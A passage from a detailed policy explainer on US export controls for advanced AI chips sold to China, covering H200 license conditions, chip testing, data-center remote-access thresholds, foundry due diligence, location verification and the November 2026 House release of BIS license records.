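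The buyer also must not transfer the weights of any model trained on the chips to a user not named in the license application, unless BIS gives permission. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would stop it from doing the same with a model trained on these H200s. BIS would have trouble enforcing this, since a file of weights does not record which chips produced it.

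The military certification depends heavily on definitions. Deccan Chronicle notes that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. BIS approved chips for all four. The Pentagon's list is separate from the EAR's definition of a military end user, which depends on what a company does, so a seller can certify that Alibaba falls outside the definition without disputing the Pentagon's listing. Alibaba and its customers can tell much better than Nvidia whether Alibaba does work for the military.

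A vague description of end use, such as "AI training and cloud services," would be accurate for any large cloud company and would give reviewers nothing to check. They could do more with the address of each data center, the number of chips there, the share the buyer will keep for its own models, and the kinds of customers that will rent the rest. But the seller has a reason to be brief, because it must keep every detail up to date and may have to answer for it. Under Part 748, false information or a failure to disclose facts can lead to administrative or criminal action.

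### Testing in the United States

Before each shipment, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the application. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and test the chips there. It can't have a financial stake in any party to the sale or be controlled by a company from Macau or a D:5 country. Chips made abroad incur a 25% duty when they enter the United States. ArentFox Schiff suggests that the duty may be how the government collects its share of the sales, since ECRA forbids it to charge fees for license applications.

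The laboratory can choose a representative sample from a batch to test, and the rule sets no minimum sample size. If 50 chips in a shipment of 5,000 exceed the stated performance, a random sample of 100 has about a 64% chance of including at least one of them.

TPP is a theoretical peak, so a chip whose actual TPP is slightly above the stated figure could still score below that figure on an ordinary speed test. The laboratory should therefore also check the chip's clock speed and count its working units.

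The exporter chooses the laboratory and pays its fees, which gives the laboratory some reason to please the exporter. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, after which the exporter loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another. Testing is still the strongest of the January checks because someone other than the buyer and seller examines the chips themselves, but it can only establish what the chips are before they leave the country.

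### Paperwork and delays

BIS estimates that the application form takes 29.7 minutes to fill in. The form is a general one that exporters also use for goods such as chemicals and machine tools. BIS expected the new policy to bring in 100 more applications a year and add 28.3 hours of work in total, or 17 minutes per application. It included a "minimal" increase for reporting laboratory results and no specific time for collecting the rest of the evidence.

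The law firm ArentFox Schiff warns of "certification risk" and expects BIS to grant licenses to exporters with "the courage and wherewithal to apply." Its account is more realistic than an estimate of half an hour. That may be enough time to type in the answers, but the seller also has to reconcile years of American shipments, get information from a foundry and obtain a customer list from a Chinese cloud company. This work is easier for Nvidia than for a smaller chip designer, which would need much of the same evidence for a much smaller order.

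The time BIS takes to decide varies widely. Reuters reported in August 2025, when thousands of applications were stuck, that the average had been 38 days per application in fiscal year 2023. A year later, companies were still complaining about long delays. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), an opinion piece by Imran Khalid, cites a US-China Business Council survey in which 82% of member companies affected by delays in licenses for China said that a Chinese or other foreign supplier was ready to take the order. The survey is weak evidence about AI chips because it covers many kinds of goods and the council's members want faster licensing.

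H200 applications seem to have moved faster. J News Network reports that Nvidia filed its application for Tencent on December 19, 2025, nearly four weeks before BIS published the rule. By May 11, 2026, BIS had approved 21 applications for H200s and MI325Xs. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up approvals. If so, staff had less time to check some unusually difficult claims.

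Applicants may also be getting less help. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) finds that the Commerce Department is engaging less with industry and emphasizing enforcement more. *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026) describes a proposal to change how BIS administers licenses, including by setting up technical advisory committees.

Chips may take a long time to arrive even after a quick approval. The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* reports that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy H200s by May 2026, but that none had received any. In July, Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few." By November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, despite having licenses to export them.

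## Checking data centers, foundries and customers before and after a sale

Many sales of advanced AI chips don't involve a license application, because the buyer is in the United States, in a country where the chips need no license, or exempt as an American company. The seller still has to identify the buyer to know whether the sale needs a license. Data center operators have to make similar checks on the companies that rent their chips, and foundries on the companies whose chips they make. Some of these checks continue long after the chips arrive.

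### Finding out who the customer is

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) has the fullest list of what a seller should ask. BIS advises sellers to look up a new customer's date of incorporation, trace its ownership to the ultimate parent, and compare the order with the customer's line of business. The seller should also get a signed end-user certificate that names every party to the deal, gives the delivery and installation addresses, and states whether the customer will use, stock, resell or rent out the chips. A reseller should name the next buyer. A cloud company should attest that it isn't providing the chips to train AI models for companies from countries of concern. The customer also promises to follow the EAR and to pass the same obligations on to its own customers.

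Smugglers can sign false certificates, so BIS also lists 11 warning signs, or "red flags." Several concern addresses, such as a home, a law office, a virtual office or a building shared with a company on a US blacklist. Others concern customers with almost no presence online. If the final recipient of a large order is a freight forwarder or a mail center, the seller should ask why, because such firms have no use for hundreds of servers. The seller should also be wary of a data center that can't confirm it has enough power, cooling and floor space. Several of the signs explicitly cover American customers, since a smuggler can buy chips legally in the United States and then export them without a license.

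Some of the warning signs are too broad to single out smugglers. One is that the customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began. That fits nearly every AI company founded since then, though BIS presumably has front companies in mind. Another is an address in a country where advanced chips need a license, which covers every customer in Saudi Arabia. A seller that refused every customer with a warning sign would win little new business, so in practice a sign is a reason to ask more questions.

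BIS recommends extra scrutiny of data centers that can run 10 megawatts or more of these servers. A standard server with eight H100s draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts could run about 7,800 H100s. BIS also suggests visiting the site or sending an independent auditor, which is probably its most useful advice because a visitor can see whether the building has the power supply and racks the customer described.

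The guidance is advisory and adds no license requirement of its own. But a seller that noticed three warning signs and asked no questions would have a weak defense, because "knowledge" includes having reason to know.

### Renting chips to companies from countries of concern

BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 left cloud computing outside the EAR. BIS (2025) qualified those opinions in a policy statement issued on the same day as the guidance. A sale to a cloud company could now need a license if the seller knew that the company would train models for customers from countries of concern, and that the models were for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Few sellers would know that much, because the models would not yet exist at the time of the sale.

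Under the November 2026 rule, the new section 744.24 requires a license, according to Morrison Foerster, if the seller knows at the time of the transaction that the chips will go into a data center anywhere in the world that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies from countries of concern. The requirement no longer depends on whether the seller knows what the model is for. The Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications case by case.

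This is a low threshold for an AI data center. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit, as do 334 chips with a TPP of 36,000, such as the B200. With eight chips per server, 95 servers of H100s or 42 of B200s are enough to exceed it. The 95 H100 servers would draw about 1 megawatt, a tenth of the level at which BIS had recommended extra scrutiny 18 months earlier.

A cluster of this size can still train a capable model, though slowly. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. At the same speed per chip, 758 H100s would need about five months.

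The threshold applies to the computing power that these customers get, whatever the size of the data center. An operator with 20,000 H100s can rent 700 of them to Chinese companies without a license under this control. It is less clear whether several customers should be counted together. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers to computing power for "an entity" from a country of concern, while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies." A cautious operator will add up the computing power of all such customers. If ten Chinese tenants rent 100 H100s each, every tenant is far below the limit, but together they have 15.8 million TPP.

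Operators also have to add up their sites if these are "linked data centers," meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents Chinese customers 400 H100s in Malaysia and 160 B200s in Indonesia:

400 × 15,832 + 160 × 36,000 = 6,332,800 + 5,760,000 = 12,092,800 TPP

Each site is at about half the limit, but if the sites are linked, the operator is over it and needs a license. Taking back three of the B200s would lower the total to 11,984,800.

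Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping the chips that serve customers from countries of concern separate from their other chips. An operator could also try to stay under the limit by splitting one customer's workload between two unconnected sites. This would seriously hamper training, because the chips constantly exchange data, but it would affect running a finished model much less, because each site can serve its own users. The control is therefore likely to hinder training more than use, even though BIS wants to restrict both.

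The control also covers later changes of use. If an operator bought its chips to serve a local bank and then rents more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company, the change counts as an in-country transfer and needs a license. An operator already renting 700 H100s to Chinese customers needs a license before those customers add another 58. Operators therefore have to check a tenant again whenever it expands or changes owners.

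### What an operator has to ask its tenants

Many cloud companies let customers open an account with little more than an email address and a credit card, which isn't enough information to apply this control. The operator needs to know where each tenant's ultimate parent has its headquarters. BIS also expects it to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons from countries of concern. A Singaporean startup with a Chinese minority shareholder may pass the headquarters test, but the operator should still know about the shareholder and whether it controls the company.

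The operator also needs to know about its tenants' customers, because indirect access counts. A tenant in Dubai might rent 1,000 H100s and resell access by the hour to customers in Shenzhen. The operator would see only the Dubai tenant unless the contract required it to identify its customers and report changes.

Next, the operator has to record how many chips of each model these tenants can use at once, across all linked sites. TPP is a rate, so 758 H100s have the same TPP whether a customer rents them for an afternoon or a year. Ordinary cloud bills would not show how many chips a customer used at once because they add up chip-hours, and 100 H100s used for a 30-day month come to the same total as 3,000 used for one day.

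The operator may also need to know what the tenant is computing, because BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems," such as those that choose which products or videos to show a user. BIS says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption helps Chinese shopping and video companies that serve customers abroad, but an operator can't easily check whether a tenant qualifies. The same chips could both rank videos and train a language model, and cloud companies often promise not to look at their tenants' work. Large recommenders also increasingly use the same kind of neural network as language models. An operator can ask for a written statement and compare it with the tenant's power use and network traffic, which give only indirect evidence.

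### Existing services and the objections to the rule

Data centers that already provided this much computing power to companies from countries of concern have 90 days from November 19, 2026, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. If they miss the deadline and continue the service, they "face future export restrictions," which presumably means they could lose access to new chips. The rule's text gives the 90 days to existing data center services and a separate 30 days to qualifying shipments already on their way, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the 90 days as time for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales.

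The operator must obtain the license, not just apply for it, within 90 days. BIS's review can take that long or longer, so an operator that applied on the first day could still miss the deadline.

Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about earlier data center deals "significant but contestable." The dispute is over whether operators that rented chips to Chinese companies before November 2026 were already breaking the law. Operators can cite BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions in their defense, which the new rule narrows but does not entirely overturn, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. If BIS now argues that many of those deals were illegal, an operator that applies for a license to continue one may be giving the government evidence to use against the operator.

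Morrison Foerster also expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be important subjects in industry comments, which BIS is accepting until January 19, 2027. BIS put the rule into effect before receiving any comments, so companies must comply with these provisions during the comment period.

The five countries that now need licenses have their own complaint, because BIS has publicly described them as diversion risks. Singapore's government responded that it does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws, and it is discussing the details with US officials (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Washington's concern has some basis, since Johnson cites reports that chips from $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed may have reached China. But a license requirement for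 a whole country also burdens operators with no connection to such deals.

### Data centers that BIS approves in advance

An operator outside the arms-embargoed countries can ask BIS to approve it as a data center validated end user. If BIS approves, suppliers can ship it advanced chips without applying for a license each time. BIS created this status in October 2024 for countries where the chips would otherwise need a license (Federal Register, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, 2024).

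In return, the operator has to open much of its business to the US government. The version of BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* in force in June 2026 asks for its ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and for any relationships with governments, armed forces or blacklisted companies. The operator must list the controlled items it wants and explain why it needs them. It also has to describe:

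- the guards, monitoring and access rules at each site, including which employees can reach the chips in person or over the network
- the network's design and the companies that provide its services
- how much computing power each kind of use requires
- how it will keep certain Chinese equipment out of the data center and its supply chain
- how it will investigate and report security incidents

The operator must also agree to on-site reviews by US officials. BIS evaluates the application with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Approval also depends partly on whether the operator's government has given the United States assurances about how the technology will be used. BIS can attach conditions, such as a limit on the computing power the operator provides to companies from countries of concern.

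According to the Federal Register, an approved operator may have to report twice a year on its chip inventory, when each delivery arrived and who received it, how it is using the computing power, and who its customers are. It cannot transfer the chips to another company in the same country, and it can move them only to another of its own approved sites. The regular reports are more useful to BIS than a single application because BIS can compare each one with the last. If 500 chips disappear from the inventory, the operator has to explain where they went.

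The program's status after November 2026 is less certain. The original version is older than the Diffusion Rule, so rescinding that rule would not by itself abolish it. But the Diffusion Rule had rewritten the program, adding a "national" category of validated end user, and only applicants in that category had to list their current and potential customers. Under the October 2024 version, every data center applicant had to provide that list. The November rule amends the part of the regulations that contains the program, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not mention the program in its summary of the changes. An operator should confirm with BIS which version applies before preparing an application. If the original program has survived, it may appeal to operators in Malaysia and the four other countries newly subject to licensing.

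### What foundries and packagers have to establish

In October 2024, analysts took apart an AI chip made by Huawei, which is on a US blacklist, and found a die that TSMC had manufactured. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. The case showed how a foundry can make a customer's design without knowing who will end up with the chips.

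Three months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its foundry due diligence rule, which it said responded to public requests for more guidance. The rule requires a foundry to presume that an advanced logic chip is a data center accelerator in the strictest category, 3A090.a, unless the foundry can establish otherwise. The presumption covers logic chips made with processes of the 16- or 14-nanometer generation or newer. These include many phone and laptop chips, so foundries need a practical way to clear ordinary products.

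The January 2025 version gave foundries two main options. One was to accept the specifications of a designer that BIS had approved, or of an "authorized" designer that met certain conditions, including on where it was based. For authorized designers, the foundry had to vet the customer and report to BIS.

The other way relied on the number of transistors in the finished, packaged chip. If the foundry packaged the chip itself outside the countries of concern, or an approved packager did, and the total was below 30 billion, the foundry could treat it as something other than a data center accelerator. The rule allowed higher totals in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory. Foundries can estimate the number from the size of the die and the density of the process:

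Transistors ≈ die area × transistors per square millimeter

An H100 has about 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimeters, or 98 million per square millimeter. At that density, a chip reaches the limit of 30 billion transistors at about 305 square millimeters. A designer can't avoid the limit by dividing the product into several small dies, because the count covers everything in the package. The packager matters because it sees how many dies go together and whether there is high-bandwidth memory next to them, while the foundry may see only one of the dies.

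Transistor count is a crude measure, since a large laptop processor can have more than 30 billion. But the foundry can check the count against the design files and the wafers, so it doesn't have to trust the designer's description of the chip's market. Vetting designers is less reliable because it depends on corporate records and the designer's own answers. Such checks might not have flagged Sophgo, which was a real company with real products.

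The November 2026 rule restricted the ways to overcome the presumption. According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects designers that BIS has neither approved nor authorized, and their options depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. BIS's summary refers to designers in places where advanced chips need a license, which now include Singapore and Malaysia. A small designer in one of these places may have trouble getting even an ordinary chip made unless it is first approved or authorized.

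### Reports under the exemption for American companies

An American company can receive chips in the five newly restricted countries without a license only if the seller files reports. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter, reexporter or transferor must file them. An American cloud company that buys servers in Malaysia from a Taiwanese manufacturer therefore depends on that manufacturer to file correctly. A contract term requiring the manufacturer to do so would be sensible, since the exemption lasts only as long as the seller meets the reporting requirements. The seller should also keep the ownership records showing that the buyer qualifies, in case BIS later asks why it did not apply for a license.

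The exemption removes only the license requirement for those five destinations. The remote-access control still applies, so an American cloud company in Malaysia that wants to rent 758 H100s to Chinese customers has to consider section 744.24 like any other operator. A report of the sale to the American company would not by itself identify who rents the chips a year later.

### Checking where a chip is by signal delay

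All these checks rely on documents or occasional visits. A chip could instead help prove its own location. In the Diffusion Rule's version of *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*, BIS asked national validated end users how they could verify that chips had not left the approved country, and gave "ping times to nearby secure servers" as an example. A ping time is how long a message takes to reach another computer and return.

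To check a location, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs this number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result. The server verifies the signature, which only that chip could have produced, and measures how long the reply took. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

Maximum distance = (total time − time the chip takes to sign) × signal speed ÷ 2

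The division by two accounts for the return trip. Light travels about 300 kilometers per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in ordinary optical fiber. Ignoring the signing time, the limits are:

| Time until reply | Maximum distance in a vacuum | Maximum distance in fiber |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
| 2 milliseconds | 300 km | 200 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
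| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be just across the border in Malaysia. The nearest part of China, Hainan, is nearly 2,000 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds even at the speed of light in a vacuum. A valid reply after 2 milliseconds proves that the chip is not in China. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. Putting another computer near the server doesn't help the smuggler, because that computer lacks the key and has to forward the message to the real chip.

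A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because cables rarely run straight and routers add delays. A chip in Malaysia might take 20 milliseconds to answer on a busy network. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result. Accuracy depends mostly on having a server nearby and a good connection. The method can easily distinguish Malaysia from China but is less reliable near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometers from China, so a reply to a server there would have to arrive in under a millisecond to rule out a chip on the Chinese side.

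The test identifies a particular chip and shows that it was running, connected and within a certain distance at a certain time. It does not show who owns or is renting the chip or what it is computing, so it can't detect a Chinese company using a chip in Malaysia over the network. Someone who collected replies from a whole fleet could still learn how many chips a customer had in each region and when it switched them on, which many customers would regard as confidential. The method also fails if a smuggler extracts the key, and a disconnected chip gives no reply. A missing reply would give an inspector a reason to visit, though it would not prove smuggling.

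### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a companion bill in the House. As introduced, the act would require covered chips to have location verification before export, starting within 180 days of enactment. Exporters would also have to tell BIS promptly if they received credible information that a chip had moved from its authorized location, gone to another user or been tampered with. Chipmakers could verify location using signal delay or another feasible method.

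Nvidia has objected to building controls into its chips. In an August 2025 post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware," its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that hidden access to a chip, or a way to disable it remotely, would give hackers a permanent weakness to exploit and damage trust in American technology. The concern was partly commercial, since Chinese officials had summoned Nvidia a few days earlier over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip.

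Supporters reply that checking a chip's location is different from controlling the chip. A signed answer to a random number does not let the server read a customer's data or turn the chip off, and the customer could know exactly what the software sends. For location verification, this is a good answer to the objection about kill switches. But the bill as introduced also orders the government to study additional security mechanisms and allows it to require them later, so Nvidia has some reason to worry about what might follow. Any new code that accepts outside messages also adds some risk, even if it only signs them.

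Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location verification software that uses the delay in communicating with its servers, which weakens any argument that the method is impractical. The software would be optional for customers and available first for Blackwell chips. An honest data center might install it to keep track of its equipment, but a smuggler would not, so it can do little against diversion unless sellers make it a condition of sale. BIS did not list location verification among the changes in its November 2026 rule, so a general requirement depends on Congress passing the bill.

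## What the filings reveal, how they become public and how to limit it

License applications, customer checks and inventory reports give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) detailed information about the AI chip business that rivals, investors and foreign governments would also like to have. A single number from a file can reveal a lot when combined with a public datasheet or a typical price, so they would rarely need the whole file.

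### What a reader can infer from each document

| What a company discloses | What a reader could infer | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Units of a chip shipped to US customers | Revenue and market share for that chip | Rival chipmakers, investors |
| Foundry plans and delivery times | Production capacity and the length of the queue | Rivals that need the same foundry, customers negotiating prices |
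| Size, date and address of an order | How large a model the buyer could train, and roughly when | Rival AI developers, foreign intelligence |
| Site security and network design | Which people or connections an intruder should target | Foreign intelligence, criminals |
| List of tenants | A cloud company's largest customers | Rival cloud companies, investors |
| Details of past sales and services | Possible violations | BIS |

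Nvidia publishes its data center revenue but not its sales of each chip, so almost no one outside the company knows how many H200s it has shipped to American customers. Anyone who learned that number could multiply it by a typical price to estimate the revenue. They could also divide it by 86, the ratio of a wafer's area to an H200 die's, to get a minimum for the number of wafers Nvidia used, since fewer than 86 whole dies fit on a round wafer. A million H200s, for example, take at least 11,600 wafers. AMD, which also buys its chips from TSMC, could use such a figure to judge how much of TSMC's capacity is left and how much to bid for it.

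An order can also reveal a developer's training plans. At DeepSeek's speed per chip, 75,000 H200s would provide the 2.788 million chip-hours behind its V3 model in about 37 hours, and 58 times as many in 90 days. A buyer sending all the chips to one address is probably planning a much larger model, while one sending them to ten cities is more likely to be serving users. The delivery date, plus a few months for installation, suggests when training could begin, and a rival might hurry its own release in response. This is only a guess, since the buyer may have ordered extra chips, expecting officials to approve only part of the order.

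Security plans can do harm for longer because a building's layout and cabling may stay the same for years, even though guard schedules soon go out of date. Operators that seek BIS's advance approval also name the companies that provide their network services and the employees who can reach the chips. A spy who wanted to steal a model's weights could try to bribe one of those employees, or break into the smallest of those companies first.

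A tenant list reveals the most when compared with an earlier one. If a tenant has gone from 2,000 H100s to 500, the cloud company has lost about $26 million in annual revenue, assuming an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour. A competitor would learn that the tenant is moving its business elsewhere, and an investor would learn of the loss before the quarterly results.

BIS can also use a company's filings against the company, so operators with older Chinese contracts have reason to worry about applying for a license. BIS may share licensing information case by case with federal agencies that don't help enforce the controls. A Chinese cloud company that describes its data center to Nvidia for a license application therefore has to assume that American intelligence agencies may read the description.

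### Who is allowed to see the filings

Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), found in the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section, requires the government to withhold information it obtains in connection with license applications, required reports and investigations. It also covers the licenses themselves and requests to classify a chip. The Secretary of Commerce can allow a release by determining that it is "in the national interest."

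Section 748.1(c) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), part of BIS's *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, is worded more loosely. It bars public release without approval from the Secretary or the under secretary who runs BIS, and it mentions no national-interest test. The May 2026 version still cited the Export Administration Act, most of which Congress repealed in 2018. ECRA prevails where it differs from the regulation.

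Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets or confidential financial figures without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their job. The act is aimed at executive branch officials, so it offers little protection against disclosure by Congress.

Anyone can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act, but its third exemption covers records that another statute protects, and ECRA protects these filings. A separate exemption covers trade secrets and confidential business information. In *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (D.C. Cir. 2003), a research group had asked for details of license applications for China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia, including the applicants, end users, values and each agency's recommendation. The Commerce Department released only totals by country, and the court upheld that decision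 under the export law that preceded ECRA.

Congress has much better access. Under ECRA, BIS must give the information to any committee or subcommittee "of appropriate jurisdiction" if its chairman or ranking minority member requests it. The ranking minority member is the senior member from the party that doesn't control the chamber, so that party can obtain license files without the majority's consent. The Government Accountability Office can obtain them too, but it may pass confidential information only to Congress.

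Publishing the information is harder, because a committee may not disclose anything "submitted on a confidential basis" unless "the full committee determines" that withholding it "is contrary to the national interest." The statute does not specify whether the committee must hold a recorded vote, and section 1761(h) contains no penalty for a committee that ignores the restriction.

### The House release of November 2026

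Two senior Democrats used this power on December 22, 2025, two weeks after President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. Representative Gregory Meeks of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and Senator Elizabeth Warren of the Senate Banking Committee demanded the license files. Gregory Meeks's office (2025) said in *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* that they wanted applications, approvals, conditions and supporting evidence by January 12, and a briefing before BIS approved any sale.

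The public release came from a Republican. On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published BIS records of applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China between December 2025 and May 2026. Companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 chips, according to J News Network, and BIS had approved 879,868, or about 26%. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists many of the buyers:

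| Seller | Buyer | Chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent | 75,000 each |
| Nvidia | Baidu | 43,000 |
| Nvidia | BYD | 4,000 |
| Nvidia | Others (by subtraction) | 307,868 |
| AMD | DiDi, Kuaishou, and subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent | 75,000 each |

AMD's four approvals total 300,000 chips, which leaves 579,868 for Nvidia. That matches the Washington Post's figure of "almost 580,000," quoted in Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026).

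Seven of the approvals are for exactly 75,000 chips, which suggests that officials set a ceiling for each buyer. If so, the ceiling seems to have applied separately to each seller, because ByteDance and Tencent were each approved for 150,000 chips by using both sellers. Nvidia had requested 445,000 H200s for Tencent, and only 17% of them were approved. Future applicants could use these numbers to decide how many chips to request.

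The records are dated May 11, 2026, and mark the transactions "Approved, not shipped." EconoTimes explains that this label describes licensing decisions, and the records can't show what happened later. Reuters has since reported that several large Chinese internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia also disclosed $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from sales of H200 and related chips in China, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). If we roughly assume that H200s made up all of that revenue and cost $25,000 to $30,000 each, Nvidia sold 80,000 to 96,000 that quarter, about a sixth of the number approved.

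Some critics confused approvals with shipments. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that over 30% of the AI chips "sent to China" went to companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD do account for 31% of the chips that BIS approved, but the records don't show how many each received. Inquisitr, citing Bloomberg Law, reports that the Pentagon added some buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licenses.

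More seriously, J News Network reports that three intermediaries, Maginfra, New Matrix and Aivres Systems, appeared on multiple Nvidia applications, and that the committee cited public reports of diversion risks at all three. Yet the committee says every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low." Mast called Maginfra and New Matrix "fake companies," though he spoke only of what it would mean "if BIS approved" sales to them. The New York Times had already reported that both had empty offices and ties to companies under sanctions. *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*, which Tom's Hardware published before the committee's release, covered the Times investigation.

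It is unclear whether the committee followed ECRA's procedure. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced that Mast had "exercised his authorities" under the act, but the act gives the decision to the full committee. Inquisitr reports that members voted that day to publish the documents, while AsiaOne and EconoTimes mention only the chairman. If the full committee did not decide to publish them, by vote or otherwise, a company could argue that the release was unlawful. It would still have trouble winning damages, because the Constitution protects legislators from lawsuits over their legislative work. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that this protection does not cover press releases, which might give a company a counterargument.

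### Estimating American sales from Chinese approvals

Because the 50% cap compares shipments of the same chip in both markets, its TPP cancels out:

US shipments ≥ 2 × shipments to China and Macau

If Nvidia ships all 579,868 H200s, it must have shipped at least 1,159,736 to American customers. AMD's 300,000 MI325Xs would imply at least 600,000 in the United States. The real totals could be much higher.

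The estimate works only if the chips ship. If Nvidia shipped 80,000 to 96,000, the minimum falls to between 160,000 and 192,000, and an investor learns very little from that about a company of Nvidia's size. The records also begin in December 2025, before the government announced the cap. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported that announcement in January. Even under the new rule, BIS may have approved an export before the seller supplied its American sales figures, because it accepts a promise to provide the certification before export.

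Because of these limits, an analyst who treated the approvals as proof of 600,000 American sales of AMD's MI325X would be taking a considerable risk. Even at $10,000 each, probably a low price, that many chips would have brought in $6 billion. AMD reported a little over $5 billion in revenue from all its data center accelerators in 2024, the year the MI325X went on sale, though it may have sold enough since then to reach 600,000.

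The gap between requests and approvals may be more useful to AMD's and Nvidia's Chinese competitors. As of May, it was 2,564,292 chips that Chinese companies apparently wanted and could not get from the United States. Huawei can use this figure as an estimate of unmet demand, and some of the companies are named. The true demand is probably lower, since buyers may have asked for extra or placed overlapping orders with several sellers.

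### The arguments over publishing license data

The best argument for publishing the data is that outsiders can check claims that BIS may not have checked well. A reporter can visit a buyer's office in Beijing. An American cloud company that has waited months for chips can object if a seller certifies that nobody is waiting. Congress can ask why every application carried a "low" risk rating. Meeks said BIS "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little scrutiny," a charge that would have been hard to test if the records had been withheld.

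Publication also gave BIS some support. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, noted that BIS had approved about a quarter of the requested chips and said it did not seem to be approving everything "willy nilly." BIS said that its decisions involve several agencies and that it had also told Congress about denials. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether officials reviewed buyers carefully, because they could have cut every order by three-quarters without doing so.

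One argument against publishing the filings is that sellers, who have to describe their buyers' plans and customers, will write as little as they can if they expect a committee to publish their answers. BIS would then have less to check. Publication also exposes buyers to their own governments. Patrick Moorhead, another analyst, said H200 sales were limited because Beijing had not authorized imports. Chinese officials can now see which companies sought American chips anyway, and how many chips they sought. Some foreign buyers may prefer a supplier whose government requires less information.

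There is little direct evidence of financial harm so far. Nvidia's shares fell 3.3% and AMD's 7.7% on the day of the release, but the Nasdaq also fell 2.2%. Nvidia's shares had already been falling for days, and EconoTimes reported that California's attorney general subpoenaed the company at about the same time in a separate investigation of its China sales. Nobody can say how much of the drop was due to the license data.

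Oversight and commercial secrecy conflict less than either side suggests, because they mostly concern different parts of the file. To find a front company, the public needs the names and addresses of buyers and middlemen. Rivals and investors care more about exact quantities, prices and delivery dates. The government could publish the names soon after approval and the quantities a year or two later, but it would have to withhold site security plans much longer. Releasing only totals, like those Commerce gave the Wisconsin research group, would have protected companies better but would not have drawn attention to Maginfra.

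### Earlier cases, proven and feared

There are more cases of companies fearing leaks than of proven leaks. In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the Commerce Department asked chipmakers for their inventories, order backlogs, production times and three largest customers for each product. Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that the government had other tools if companies refused. South Korean officials and companies objected to the breadth of the request. In Taiwan, TSMC promised to protect its customers' confidential information. The objectors had an obvious commercial reason to worry, because Intel was trying to win foundry customers from TSMC and Samsung.

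TSMC answered by the November deadline but said it had given no customer-specific data. In January 2022, Commerce published combined results from more than 150 responses. They showed that chip buyers' median inventory had dropped from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five. Commerce had apparently learned what it needed about the shortage without getting everything it had asked for. Nobody has shown that a company's answers leaked to a rival.

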